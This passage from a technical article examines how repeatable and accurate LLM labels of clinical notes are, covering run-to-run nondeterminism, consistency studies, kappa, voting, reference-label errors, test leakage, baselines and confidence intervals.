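A hospital with its own server could instead send notes one at a time to keep the batch size constant, but this leaves most of the processor idle. It might also have to switch off the cache, which reuses calculations for prompts that begin alike, because LMSYS lists the cache as another cause of changed outputs.

Rounding errors are less likely to affect labels than long answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities shifted over 50 runs in four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each model ran on a single processor, in batches of 2 to 16 requests. Larger batches gave larger shifts. The make of processor hardly mattered, and neither did model size in a further test of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant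 for those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this. With only two possible tokens, the probability of one of them is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

where *d* is the difference between their scores. A small rounding error δ in *d* changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. That is 0.25δ when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.01δ when *p* is 0.99. With greedy decoding, the label changes only if the error reverses the order of two nearly tied labels. Fu and colleagues suggest that a team could therefore estimate its exposure from the probabilities of a single run instead of repeating the run many times.

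A model that reasons before it gives a label writes many more tokens, and the top candidates for any of them may be nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of processors or the processor version altered the answers. The effect was greatest in reasoning models, where a tiny difference early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different conclusion.

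### Software, compression and model versions

Two programs that run the same model file may give different answers because they do the arithmetic differently, apply different chat templates or have different default settings. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026) asked several models 60 yes-or-no questions about HIV drugs, five times each. When Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters was run from a script, its repeated answers agreed with a kappa of 0.96. Agreement between the script and a chat platform at the same university had a kappa of 0.63. The platform also sent earlier questions along with each new one, so the two set-ups differed in their prompts as well as their software.

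Quantisation saves memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which rounds every parameter slightly. The compressed model may label some notes differently from the original every time, so detecting the change requires comparing the two models' labels rather than rerunning the compressed one. Fu and colleagues cite research in which 32-bit arithmetic gave more stable results than 16-bit but used more memory. The Lausanne hospital that had to load its models at 32 bits may therefore have gained some stability.

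A new version of a model can give different labels even if its name and size are almost the same. On the HIV questions, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, agreed with a kappa of only 0.51. Murin's labels for the main reason for admission also depended heavily on the model. A hospital can avoid such changes by using an open-weight model, but only if someone keeps the file. Prosperi and colleagues had to replace one of their open models partway through the study because their university's computing cluster no longer offered it.

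### An example store that has grown

Dynamic prompting can also change a note's label. When the team adds passages to the example store, the search may return different examples for an old note, which changes the prompt. Greedy decoding and adding numbers in a fixed order cannot prevent this. Hydari and Iqbal make the general point that a request has not really been repeated if the system has retrieved different material for it.

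In the invented example of the widow who stopped smoking in 2010, the three most similar stored passages were labelled social history, social history and past medical history. Suppose the team adds two passages about patients who gave up smoking after a heart attack, both labelled past medical history, with similarities of 0.84 and 0.83. Only one of the old examples, a social history passage at 0.86, still ranks above them, so the prompt now has two examples of past medical history and one of social history. Models tend to favour the more frequent label, so the answer may change.

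Even a modest addition affects many notes. If the new passages come from the same kinds of notes as the old ones, each is as likely as any other to be among the most similar. When a store grows from *n* to *n* + *m* passages, the chance that all *k* examples for a note stay the same is about

(*n* / (*n* + *m*))<sup>*k*</sup>

With five examples per prompt, adding 20 passages to a store of 200 gives about 38% of notes at least one new example, and doubling the store to 400 gives about 97% at least one. Most of these notes will probably keep their labels, but the only way to find out how many is to label them again. Correcting a wrong label in the store or replacing the embedding model also changes prompts, and so can change labels.

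### Ten repeats of the same question

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM tested how consistently open models answer the same question. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge and has four options per question, and MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam with five options each. Each model answered every question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). The team called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times out of ten. The table shows the MMLU-Redux results for eight of the models.

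| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1.0 | Consistently wrong at 0.3 | Mean accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 62% | 50% | 22% | 0.645 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 53% | 25% | 11% | 10% | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% | 33% | 0.485 |
| Granite 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 78% | 57% | 44% | 21% | 0.640 |
| Granite 3.1 8B, base | 63% | 28% | 11% | 18% | 0.575 |
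| Mixtral 8x7B | 99% | 98% | 98% | 29% | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 18% | 0.805 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 91% | 87% | 15% | 0.826 |

The three larger models were far more consistent than the small ones, and temperature had less effect on them. Instruction tuning made the small models much more consistent. At a temperature of 1.0, the base version of Llama 3 8B was consistent on only one question in nine.

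The overall scores did not show this instability. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B at temperature 0.3, accuracy varied over the ten runs with a standard deviation of only 0.002, although the model gave unstable answers to about a fifth of the questions. Over a large test, changes in individual answers nearly cancel out. Suppose 180 of the 1,273 MedQA questions are coin tosses for a model. The number of these it gets right has a standard deviation of √(180 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 6.7, which is about half a percentage point of accuracy. A hospital that gets the same accuracy on two runs therefore can't conclude that each note got the same label both times.

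Consistent answers were also often wrong. The same Llama model was consistently wrong on 22% of all the questions, which was more than a quarter of the questions it answered consistently.

MedQA is more relevant to medicine, and the results on it are worse. Pinhanez and colleagues tested four small models with extra medical training, the four models they were derived from, and six Granite models. The table shows eight of the fourteen.

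| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 1.0 | Consistently right at 0.3 | Consistently wrong at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 (medical) | 96% | 88% | 71% | 24% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B (medical) | 88% | 61% | 66% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 87% | 55% | 50% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 43% | 23% | 54% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 75% | 35% | 25% | 49% |
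| Granite 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 75% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| MedAlpaca 7B (medical) | 49% | 17% | 14% | 35% |
| Llama 1 7B | 20% | 18% | 0% | 20% |

Mistral 7B gave consistent answers to 79% of the medical questions, but more than two-thirds of those answers were wrong. Medical training had mixed results. Bio-Medical Llama 3 was far more accurate than the Llama model it was based on but hardly more consistent, and BioMistral was slightly less consistent than Mistral. The figure for MedLlama3 is uncertain because the percentages in its row of the published results add up to more than 100%.

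Requiring at least nine matching answers out of ten is also a fairly lenient test. A model that gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time passes with probability 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.74, so some of the questions counted as consistent would still get a different answer on one run in ten.

The study used exam questions rather than clinical notes. An exam question tests what a model knows, but a note often states the answer, as in "denies fever", and the model's probabilities may then be close to 0 or 1. Labels on such notes should be more stable than these results suggest. The lowest temperature tested was 0.3, so the study does not measure greedy decoding, the usual setting for labelling.

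### Other tests of repeated runs

Some large models, but not all, also did better on the HIV questions. Over five runs at default settings, kappa was 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B run from the script, 0.62 for Llama 3.1 70B and about 0.3 for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B's score partly reflects how it phrased its answers, because people had to interpret replies that were not a clear yes or no. These made up about a tenth of all replies in the study, and most came from Mistral and Mixtral models.

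Prosperi and colleagues then attached a document about HIV treatment to each question and asked for a brief explanation. Kappa fell from 0.96 to 0.78 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.77 to 0.68 for GPT-4o. Dynamic prompting also adds text to the prompt, so repeatability measured without examples may not hold with them. Repeatable answers can also be wrong. Llama 3.3's answers from the script agreed with the intended answers at a kappa of only 0.15, although the intended answers were a weak standard, since Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o had written them and the experts who reviewed them doubted many.

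At temperature zero, a small model can give the same answer every time and still be an outlier among other models. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 short ethical dilemmas, three times each. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B gave the same yes or no all three times on all 60, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers, did so on 51. Llama answered yes 16.7% of the time, against 38.9% to 44.4% for the other four models. The dilemmas have no official right answers, so this difference does not show that Llama was wrong.

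This was the same Llama model that was consistent on only 79% of the general-knowledge questions. Temperature is the most likely reason for the difference, though choosing between yes and no is also simpler than choosing among four options. The sample was also small, and a model that changes none of 60 answers could still have a true rate of change as high as about 5%.

Newer open models do not always give the same labels when rerun at temperature zero. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, had models sort 115 uses of the word "like" in English conversation into five types, and measured agreement between repeated runs with kappa. At temperatures from 0 to 1, kappa was 0.89 to 0.92 for GLM-5.1 and about 0.77 to 0.80 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro in its reasoning mode. Raising the temperature made little difference, so much of the variation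 probably came from other causes, such as rounding in long chains of reasoning. At 1.5, GLM-5.1 fell to 0.74 and the DeepSeek runs failed completely. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small closed model, gave identical labels at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. The task was linguistic, but clinical labelling also involves choosing a label from context.

### What to vary, and what to count

A test of stability should change one thing at a time and then combine the changes:

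| What to vary | How | What a changed label points to |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Same prompt, model and machine, on different days and under different loads | Random draws or rounding |
| Wordings | Several prompts that different people have written for the same label definitions | Unclear instructions or definitions |
| Example sets | The store as it is, with a tenth of its passages removed, and with new ones added | Dependence on particular examples |
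| Machines | Another processor, serving program or level of compression | Differences in arithmetic or software settings |

Labeling each note under every combination of run, prompt wording, example set and machine shows whether these factors interact, for instance whether a new wording matters more with one set of examples than with another. Three runs, three wordings, three example sets and two machines give 54 labels per note. For 200 notes that makes 10,800 labels, which take three hours to generate at one label per second.

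Without repeated runs of each combination, the team will blame a new prompt for changes that would have happened anyway. Cohen, Yu and McDougal (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated*, used closed GPT models to assign one of 19 labels to 5,133 files of computer code that simulate nerve cells. When they reran GPT-5.2 with the same prompt, 4.6% of the labels changed. A different prompt changed 8% to 9%, and switching between GPT-5.2 and a smaller GPT model changed 11% to 14%. A rerun alone therefore changed roughly half as many labels as a new prompt did.

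The simplest result to report is the flip rate, the share of notes whose label changes between runs. The flip rate depends on the number of runs, so the team must report that number too. If a model gives a note one label 90% of the time and another label 10% of the time, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, but the probability that five runs do not all agree is 0.41. To compare tests with different numbers of runs, a team can report the average disagreement between pairs of runs, which does not grow with the number of runs.

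The team should also look at which notes change labels. Cohen and colleagues asked the human labellers of part of their collection how sure they were. GPT-5.2 and the smaller model agreed on 90.3% of the files where the labellers were highly confident and 79.7% of the others. Reruns of GPT-5.2 agreed on 95.3% and 94.4%, respectively. Comparing the two models was therefore a much better way to find the hard cases than rerunning one.

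#### Kappa for several runs, and for rare labels

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels. If *n* runs label a note and *n*<sub>j</sub> of them choose label *j*, the agreement on that note is the share of pairs of runs that match:

*P* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *n*<sub>j</sub>(*n*<sub>j</sub> − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

When four of five runs answer "present" and one answers "absent", 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of runs match, so *P* is 0.6 for that note. The observed agreement is the average of *P* over all notes. The chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

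Kappa falls sharply when a label is rare. Suppose that two runs label 100 notes for a complication. Both answer yes on two notes and no on 88, so they agree on 90% of the notes. They disagree on the other ten, and each run answers yes on five of those. Each run answers yes seven times in total, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93², or 0.87, and kappa is only about 0.23. With the same 90% agreement, kappa would be 0.61 if both runs answered yes on the same ten notes, and 0.80 if each run answered yes on half the notes.

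The low kappa reflects a real inconsistency here. The two runs together flagged 12 patients, and only two of them were flagged in both. A registry that used this program to find patients with the complication would get a largely different list each time. But kappa is also unreliable when it rests on so few cases. If the runs had agreed on one more yes and one fewer no, it would have been 0.32. For a rare label, the team should therefore report how many notes got the label in every run and how many got it in only some.

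#### The 2025 framework

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, built a more general method on definitions from the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for medical AI software. Repeatability has its usual meaning in their framework, while reproducibility is agreement between prompts that the team has chosen in advance. They score each in two ways, which gives four scores between 0 and 1:

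- *Semantic repeatability* compares the meaning of the outputs. The score is the average cosine similarity *s* between the embeddings of pairs of outputs, rescaled to (*s* + 1) / 2.
- *Internal repeatability* measures how certain the model was of each token. It is 1 − *H* / log<sub>2</sub> *k*, where *H* is the average entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) over the *k* most probable tokens.
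- *Semantic reproducibility* averages the embeddings for each prompt and compares these averages between prompts.
- *Internal reproducibility* compares the average entropy between prompts.

For the example with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 1.20 bits. The maximum entropy for three labels is 1.58 bits, so the internal repeatability is 0.24. At a temperature of 0.5, the internal repeatability rises to 0.60.

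Shyr and colleagues applied the framework to 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease. They ran GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) 100 times on each case with each of five prompts, producing 912,000 outputs. The small Llama model had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets of cases. Only GPT-4's answers to the exam questions had been checked for accuracy. Among those answers, correct diagnoses were not generally more repeatable or reproducible than incorrect ones. The one exception was internal repeatability with one of the five prompts.

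The design suits clinical labelling better than the scores do. The method is for diagnoses in free text, where two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. With fixed labels, "fever present" and "fever absent" may have very similar embeddings, so the semantic scores could be high even when the label has reversed. Internal reproducibility can also miss a reversal. If one prompt gives "present" a probability of 0.95 and another gives "absent" 0.95, the entropies can be identical and the score perfect. A labelling team can keep the separation between reruns and changed prompts, and replace the semantic scores with the flip rate and kappa. Internal repeatability remains useful for finding notes that are likely to flip, because it needs no repeated runs when the label is a single token.

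### Voting

A common remedy is to run the model several times and take the most frequent label. Suppose there are two possible labels and each run independently gives the right one with probability 0.7. The majority of five runs is then right with probability 0.84. Labels are also more consistent, since two separate majorities of five agree with probability 0.73, compared with 0.58 for two single runs. But voting favors the model's most likely label whether or not it is correct, so if each run is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five is right with probability only 0.32. Greedy decoding gives nearly identical votes, so the runs have to use a higher temperature, different prompts or different examples.

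Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models*, used voting in a labelling task similar to those in a cancer registry. RECIST is a set of rules for judging from scans whether a tumour is responding to treatment. Llama 3.3 70B, running on a Munich hospital's own computers, read 142 radiology reports with their conclusions removed and chose between baseline (the first scan, for later comparison), complete response, partial response, stable disease and progressive disease.

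Accuracy was 0.72 with instructions only, at temperature zero. It rose to 0.81 when the model reasoned step by step at a temperature of 0.7 and the team took the majority of five answers. Putting the same examples in every prompt did not help. With five examples per label, accuracy was 0.65 on the 117 reports left for testing.

The gain cannot be credited to voting, because the team did not score the model on one reasoned answer per report, without the vote. The gain was also uneven. The model found 33 of the 35 reports of stable disease, up from 14, but only 17 of the 32 baseline reports, down from 27. At least ten reports therefore went from right to wrong, while the total number of correct labels rose by 13. With these counts, the standard paired test cannot give a p-value below about 0.02, yet the published value is 0.0000. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker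 than the paper suggests.

Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026), in *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, also used a vote, taking the most common of three answers. Their models looked for social determinants of health, such as living alone, unemployment or smoking, in the social history sections of notes. Each prompt contained the labelling guidelines and 50 examples. The closed model o4-mini reached a micro F1 of 0.866, close to the best trained systems, but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached only 0.591. Llama often broke the required output format or reported facts from the examples as if they were about the patient. A vote can help with such mistakes only if they differ between runs. The team tested the parts of its method on 30 notes, so it could have detected only a large effect from voting.

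One of the examples printed in the paper could cause an error that voting cannot fix. The patient "lives alone", but the label says she lives with others. Every run uses the same examples, so if the model learns the wrong rule from this one, it will probably apply it in all three runs. An ambiguous definition or a gap in the model's medical knowledge can cause the same problem.

The IBM results show how little voting can gain when most errors are of this kind. At a temperature of 0.3, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B answered 64.5% of the general-knowledge questions correctly in an average run. It was consistently right on 58%, and on another 7% its answers varied but the right option was the most common or tied for most common. A vote over all ten runs would therefore have been right on at most about 65%. For the base version at a temperature of 1.0, a vote would have raised accuracy from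 43% to at most 57%. But one run of that model at 0.3 already reached 59%, so the vote would only have recovered some of the accuracy lost to random draws.

Repeated runs may be more useful for choosing which notes a person should check. At 0.3, the instruction-tuned model's consistent answers were right 73% of the time, while its most common answer to the inconsistent questions was right only about a third of the time. A reviewer who corrected every inconsistent answer, about a fifth of the total, would have removed around 40% of the errors left after the vote. In the other 60%, the model gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten, so only a comparison with expert labels would have found them.

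## How to test accuracy on clinical records

Comparing a model's labels with reference labels can give a misleading estimate of accuracy if the reference labels contain errors, if answers leak into the prompt, or if the test notes are too few or too different from the notes the hospital wants to label.

### Reference labels

Ideally, two annotators label every test note separately under the same written guidelines, and a third person settles their differences. For *MedSlice*, two nurse practitioners labelled 653 cancer notes this way, marking the recent history and the assessment and plan. The team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the amount of text both annotators marked divided by the amount at least one marked. The index was 80% or lower in 125 notes, which the annotators relabelled in discussion with a third person. The discussion also produced the final guidelines, so the other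 528 notes kept labels made under an earlier draft. A team can avoid this by finalizing the guidelines on a small practice batch first.

When only one person labels each note, an evaluation can't separate the annotator's errors from the model's. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 380 notes and 29 conditions. A medical student labelled the 180 notes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a junior radiologist labelled the 200 from Boston, both supervised by a senior radiologist. The NIH labels include one case of anaemia from blood loss, and the Boston labels 53. The patients at the two hospitals differ, but the annotators may also have applied different standards, which can't be checked because no note has labels from both. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 of 72.5%,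 and it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the reference labels.

Annotators also overlook things. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) rechecked 40 sentences from each of four collections after models found medical terms that the annotators had missed, and put the annotation error rate at 7.5%. If reference labels are wrong in 7.5% of cases, a perfect model scores only 92.5%. Rechecking only the notes on which the model and the annotators disagree can raise the model's score but never lower it, since errors that both made stay hidden. Showing annotators the model's suggestions, as in the stroke registry study, also biases the reference labels towards the model's answers.

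Agreement between the two annotators is a yardstick for the model, and the fair comparison uses their labels from before the third person settled their disagreements. Suppose the annotators agree on 90 of 100 notes, and the third person sides with each of them on five of the other ten. Each annotator then matches the final labels on 95 notes, partly because those labels are largely their own. A model that matches the final labels on 90 notes has not necessarily done worse than a person would.

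Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models' agreement with human annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. They used 14 published political science studies, none of which involved clinical texts. For each study, three doctoral students and 13 models answered one yes-or-no question about the same 100 texts, such as whether a text concerned taxes. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha with the students between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44.

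Models and people also struggled with the same texts. On the easier tasks, the models' agreement with one student averaged about 0.89 when the other two students agreed, and 0.66 when they did not. Clearer, longer instructions for one task raised the students' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 and helped most of the recent models, but Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B did worse with them. A hospital that improves its guidelines for human annotators should check that a small model can still follow them.

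Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between model and human is not necessarily the model's error. That is sound for ambiguous texts, but the students who labeled the texts were the paper's authors and had no training or practice round. Trained annotators would probably agree more, and the models might then fall short of human agreement. Two people can also agree on a wrong label, and a clinical record sometimes contains evidence of the right one, such as the creatinine values behind a diagnosis of kidney injury. Chen (2026) tested models on clinical notes about interstitial lung disease, which scars the lungs, and found that several matched human accuracy on yes-or-no items but were less accurate on items with more options.

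### Keeping the answers out of the prompt

Clinicians often copy old text into new notes. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, cite a measurement of inpatient progress notes in which clinicians had typed only 18% of the content and had copied or imported most of the rest. In dynamic prompting, a copied passage can give the model its own answer:

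1. In March, a doctor writes in a patient's chart: "Lives alone since her husband died. Stopped smoking in 2010. Wine at weekends."
2. An expert labels the passage as social history, and the team adds it to the example store.
3. In June, another doctor copies the passage into a new note, which the team puts in the test set.
4. The embedding model turns the same words into the same embedding, so the March passage has a cosine similarity of 1 and ranks first.
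5. The software writes the March passage and its label into the prompt, just above the June passage.
6. The language model copies the label, and the team counts a correct answer.

When a test passage has a copy in the store of labelled examples, the model could repeat the copy's label without knowing what social history is, and tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that most small open models do this well. Suppose 30% of the test passages have a copy in the store, and the model labels all of these and 75% of the others correctly. Measured accuracy is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.75, or 82.5%, but the hospital can expect only 75% on new patients. The copies hardly help prompts with no examples or a few random ones, so they also exaggerate the advantage of using similar examples.

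To keep text copied between a patient's notes from appearing in both the store and the test set, a team should divide the data by patient, not by note or passage. A team with few labelled notes can instead keep them all in the store and make the search skip passages from the patient whose note it is labelling. Template sentences that recur across patients can stay, because future patients' notes will contain them too. If the hospital will go on labelling notes of patients who are already in the store, copied text will also occur in real use, and the team should report accuracy for known and new patients separately.

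Some published tests split clinical data by line instead of by note. Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026), in *Bridging the Domain Divide*, trained BERT-type models to assign a section to each line of 2,002 MIMIC notes. For some of the models, they divided the 175,703 lines between training and test without keeping notes whole, because these models read each line on its own. Lines from one note could therefore fall on both sides. Models whose split kept notes whole scored about the same (macro F1 of 0.67 to 0.69, against 0.68 to 0.69), so splitting by line probably did little harm there. It is a greater risk when testing a system that searches for the closest stored passage.

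Tuning the prompt on the test notes also inflates the score. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 100 notes, and all ten are really 80% accurate. Each measured score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would average about 86%. In practice the prompts are tested on the same notes and produce many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller, but it grows with the number of prompts. The team should choose prompts, examples and cut-offs on a separate development set and use the test set once, at the end. The patients in the test set must also be separate from those in the store.

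Another risk with public test notes is that the model may have been trained on them. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) points out that the developer of GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b does not disclose their training data, and that either model may have been trained on MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston records, or on works derived from it. Karacan and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out BERT-type models trained mainly on MIMIC and by collecting 100 new obstetric notes from their own university. They have since published those notes, so later models may have been trained on them too. The safest way for a hospital to avoid this problem is to test on its own unpublished notes.

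### What the model has to beat

An accuracy score means little without a simpler method's score on the same notes for comparison. The simplest method is a program that always gives the same answer. In the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, 1,666 of the 11,020 combinations of note and condition were positive (15.1%), so always answering yes gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 15.1% and an F1 of 26.3%. Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored exactly this, and several other small models were only a few points better.

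For dynamic prompting, the most informative baseline is a vote among the retrieved examples, without the language model. In the worked example, two of the three most similar passages were labeled social history, with similarities of 0.86 and 0.81, and the third was labeled past medical history, with a similarity of 0.74. Social history wins the vote because its similarities add up to 1.67. The vote uses the same store and search as the prompt, so any gain over it comes from the language model. That gain may be small on some tasks, since Proboszcz and Cichosz found that much of the benefit of similar examples seemed to come from their labels.

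A classifier trained on the stored embeddings uses every labelled passage instead of the top few. Logistic regression gives each label *j* a list of weights *w*<sub>j</sub> and a constant *b*<sub>j</sub>, and for a passage with embedding *x* it computes

P(*j*) = exp(*w*<sub>j</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(*w*<sub>i</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>i</sub>)

A linear classifier that takes embeddings of 768 numbers and chooses among ten labels has 7,690 weights and constants, which an ordinary computer can learn in seconds. If it is as accurate as the prompted language model, the hospital can label its notes without the language model.

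Hand-written rules sometimes outperform language models. Surana, Law and colleagues (2025), in *CNSight*, compared methods for dividing 1,000 MIMIC-IV notes into sections. GPT-5-mini, a closed model, is described as the best in the abstract, with an average F1 of 72.4, but MedSpaCy, a rule-based toolkit, has 83.2 in the results table. On whole notes, MedSpaCy scored 88.3 and GPT-5-mini 63.9. In *MedSlice*, however, MedSpaCy's average F1 on cancer notes was 0.19. The two papers scored different things (section boundaries and extracted text), but a gap this wide suggests that the result depends heavily on how regularly a hospital's staff write headings. A rule-based baseline therefore has to be run on the hospital's own notes.

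#### Trained small models

The strongest competitor to few-shot prompting is usually a small model trained on the labelled notes. *MedSlice* trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 487 notes from a breast cancer clinic, which took an hour on one processor. On notes from the digestive and neurological cancer clinics at the same institution, the trained model's F1 was 0.89 for recent history and 0.94 for assessment and plan. GPT-4o, without training on these notes, scored 0.78 and 0.79. A BERT-type model for long texts, trained on the same notes as Llama, averaged 0.62.

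In a 2026 journal paper, Hu and colleagues asked whether large language models are ready to replace BERT-type models for extracting information from clinical notes. They trained both kinds on 1,413 notes to find medical terms and link details to them, such as a drug's dose. The table shows F1 for exact matches. None of the training notes came from the last collection listed.

| Test notes from | Training notes from there | Terms, BERT | Terms, Llama 3 8B | Links, BERT | Links, Llama 3 8B |
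|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics in Texas | 1,292 | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.898 | 0.936 |
| Sample medical reports | 96 | 0.833 | 0.869 | 0.670 | 0.787 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.808 | 0.859 |
| i2b2, other hospitals' notes | 0 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.703 | 0.739 |

Llama beat BERT in every comparison, but its lead in labelling terms was less than one point when there were many training notes. Llama took 11.6 seconds per Texas note, compared with 2.9 for BERT, and its 70-billion-parameter version took about 60. Hu and colleagues recommend BERT for hospitals that already have many labelled notes and Llama for those that have few. They trained every model, so the results don't show whether putting examples in a prompt would work as well.

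Spiero and colleagues compared training with prompting on the Dutch notes about chest infections. Their best BERT-type classifier, trained on 1,600 notes, had an average macro F1 of 0.74 over the nine signs and symptoms, from 0.56 for the hardest to 0.87 for the easiest. With only 200 labelled notes, the same classifier's F1 was much lower, ranging from 0.27 to 0.47. The prompted models are a weak comparison because they were not built to follow instructions.

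Prompting may therefore work better with a store of 200 labelled passages, and training may work better with 2,000. When Chen and colleagues tested models on stigmatising language, the best prompted model reached an F1 of 0.901 with 32 randomly chosen labelled sentences, and a trained BERT-type model reached 0.931 with 3,543. The team should give each method the same labelled notes and repeat the comparison as the store grows.

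All methods also have to be scored on the same test notes. Mukherjee and colleagues excluded unanswered questions from their main scores, which made little difference for 42 of the 46 models. But an early Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave no usable answer to 65% of the questions. Its F1 was 58.7% on the questions it answered and 5.4% when the team counted the missing answers as errors.

### How sure a score is

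A model that labels 90 of 100 test notes correctly is not necessarily 90% accurate, because another 100 notes would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured accuracy, *n* is the number of notes, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For a measured accuracy of 90% on 100 notes, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. On 400 notes, it runs from about 87% to 93%, so labelling four times as many notes roughly halves the width.

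For recall, *n* is the number of true cases, which may be far smaller than the number of notes. If 20 of 1,000 notes mention a complication and the model finds 18 of them, recall is 90%, with an interval from 70% to 97%. In the Dutch notes, "absent" applied to chills in about six of 2,000 patients. Spiero and colleagues tested in five rounds of 400 notes, so each round had an average of about one such patient for measuring recall.

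An overall score can hide how uncertain the results are for rare labels. In the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, Llama 3.3's F1 of 72.5% has a narrow interval, from 70.9% to 74.2%, because it pools all 1,666 positive labels. Only 12 of these are for HIV and 19 for psychoses. A report should therefore give precision, recall, the number of true cases and an interval for every label.

#### Resampling by patient

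The Wilson formula assumes that the notes are independent, but notes about one patient share wording, conditions and often whole paragraphs. A model that misreads one of them will probably misread the others. *MedSlice* had 195 notes from its neurological clinic, but these came from only 22 patients, about nine notes each. A standard approximation for the effective number of notes is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

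where *m* is the number of notes per patient and ρ is the correlation between errors on notes of the same patient. If ρ were 0.3, the 195 notes would carry about as much information as 58 independent ones.

The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of ρ, and it also works for F1, which has no simple formula:

1. From the patients in the test set, draw as many patients as the set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
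2. Take all the notes of each drawn patient and compute the score.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the scores.
4. Drop the lowest 50 and the highest 50. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

Mukherjee and colleagues used 2,000 resamples in this way. They had one note per patient and kept the 29 answers about each note together. A team comparing two methods should score both on the same resamples and look at the interval for the difference.

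Some papers get this last step wrong by treating each resample as new evidence. Hu and colleagues scored both models on 1,000 resamples and then ran a standard significance test on the two sets of scores. *MedSlice* did much the same with 3,000 sets of scores. Drawing more resamples then shrinks the p-value, even though no one has labelled more notes. With 1,000 resamples per model, a difference a tenth the size of the sampling error can appear significant. The conclusion of *MedSlice* still holds because the intervals for Llama (0.87 to 0.91 for recent history) and GPT-4o (0.75 to 0.81) are far apart. The gain of less than one point on 50 Texas notes is much less certain. Neither kind of interval covers variation between runs, so measuring that requires the repeated runs described earlier.

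### Precision falls when a label is rare

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no labeller independently of how common the condition is. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of notes without the condition that the labeller correctly leaves unflagged. Precision depends on both and on prevalence, the share of notes that are positive:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

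Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and give it 1,000 notes:

| | Half the notes positive | 2% of the notes positive |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 20 |
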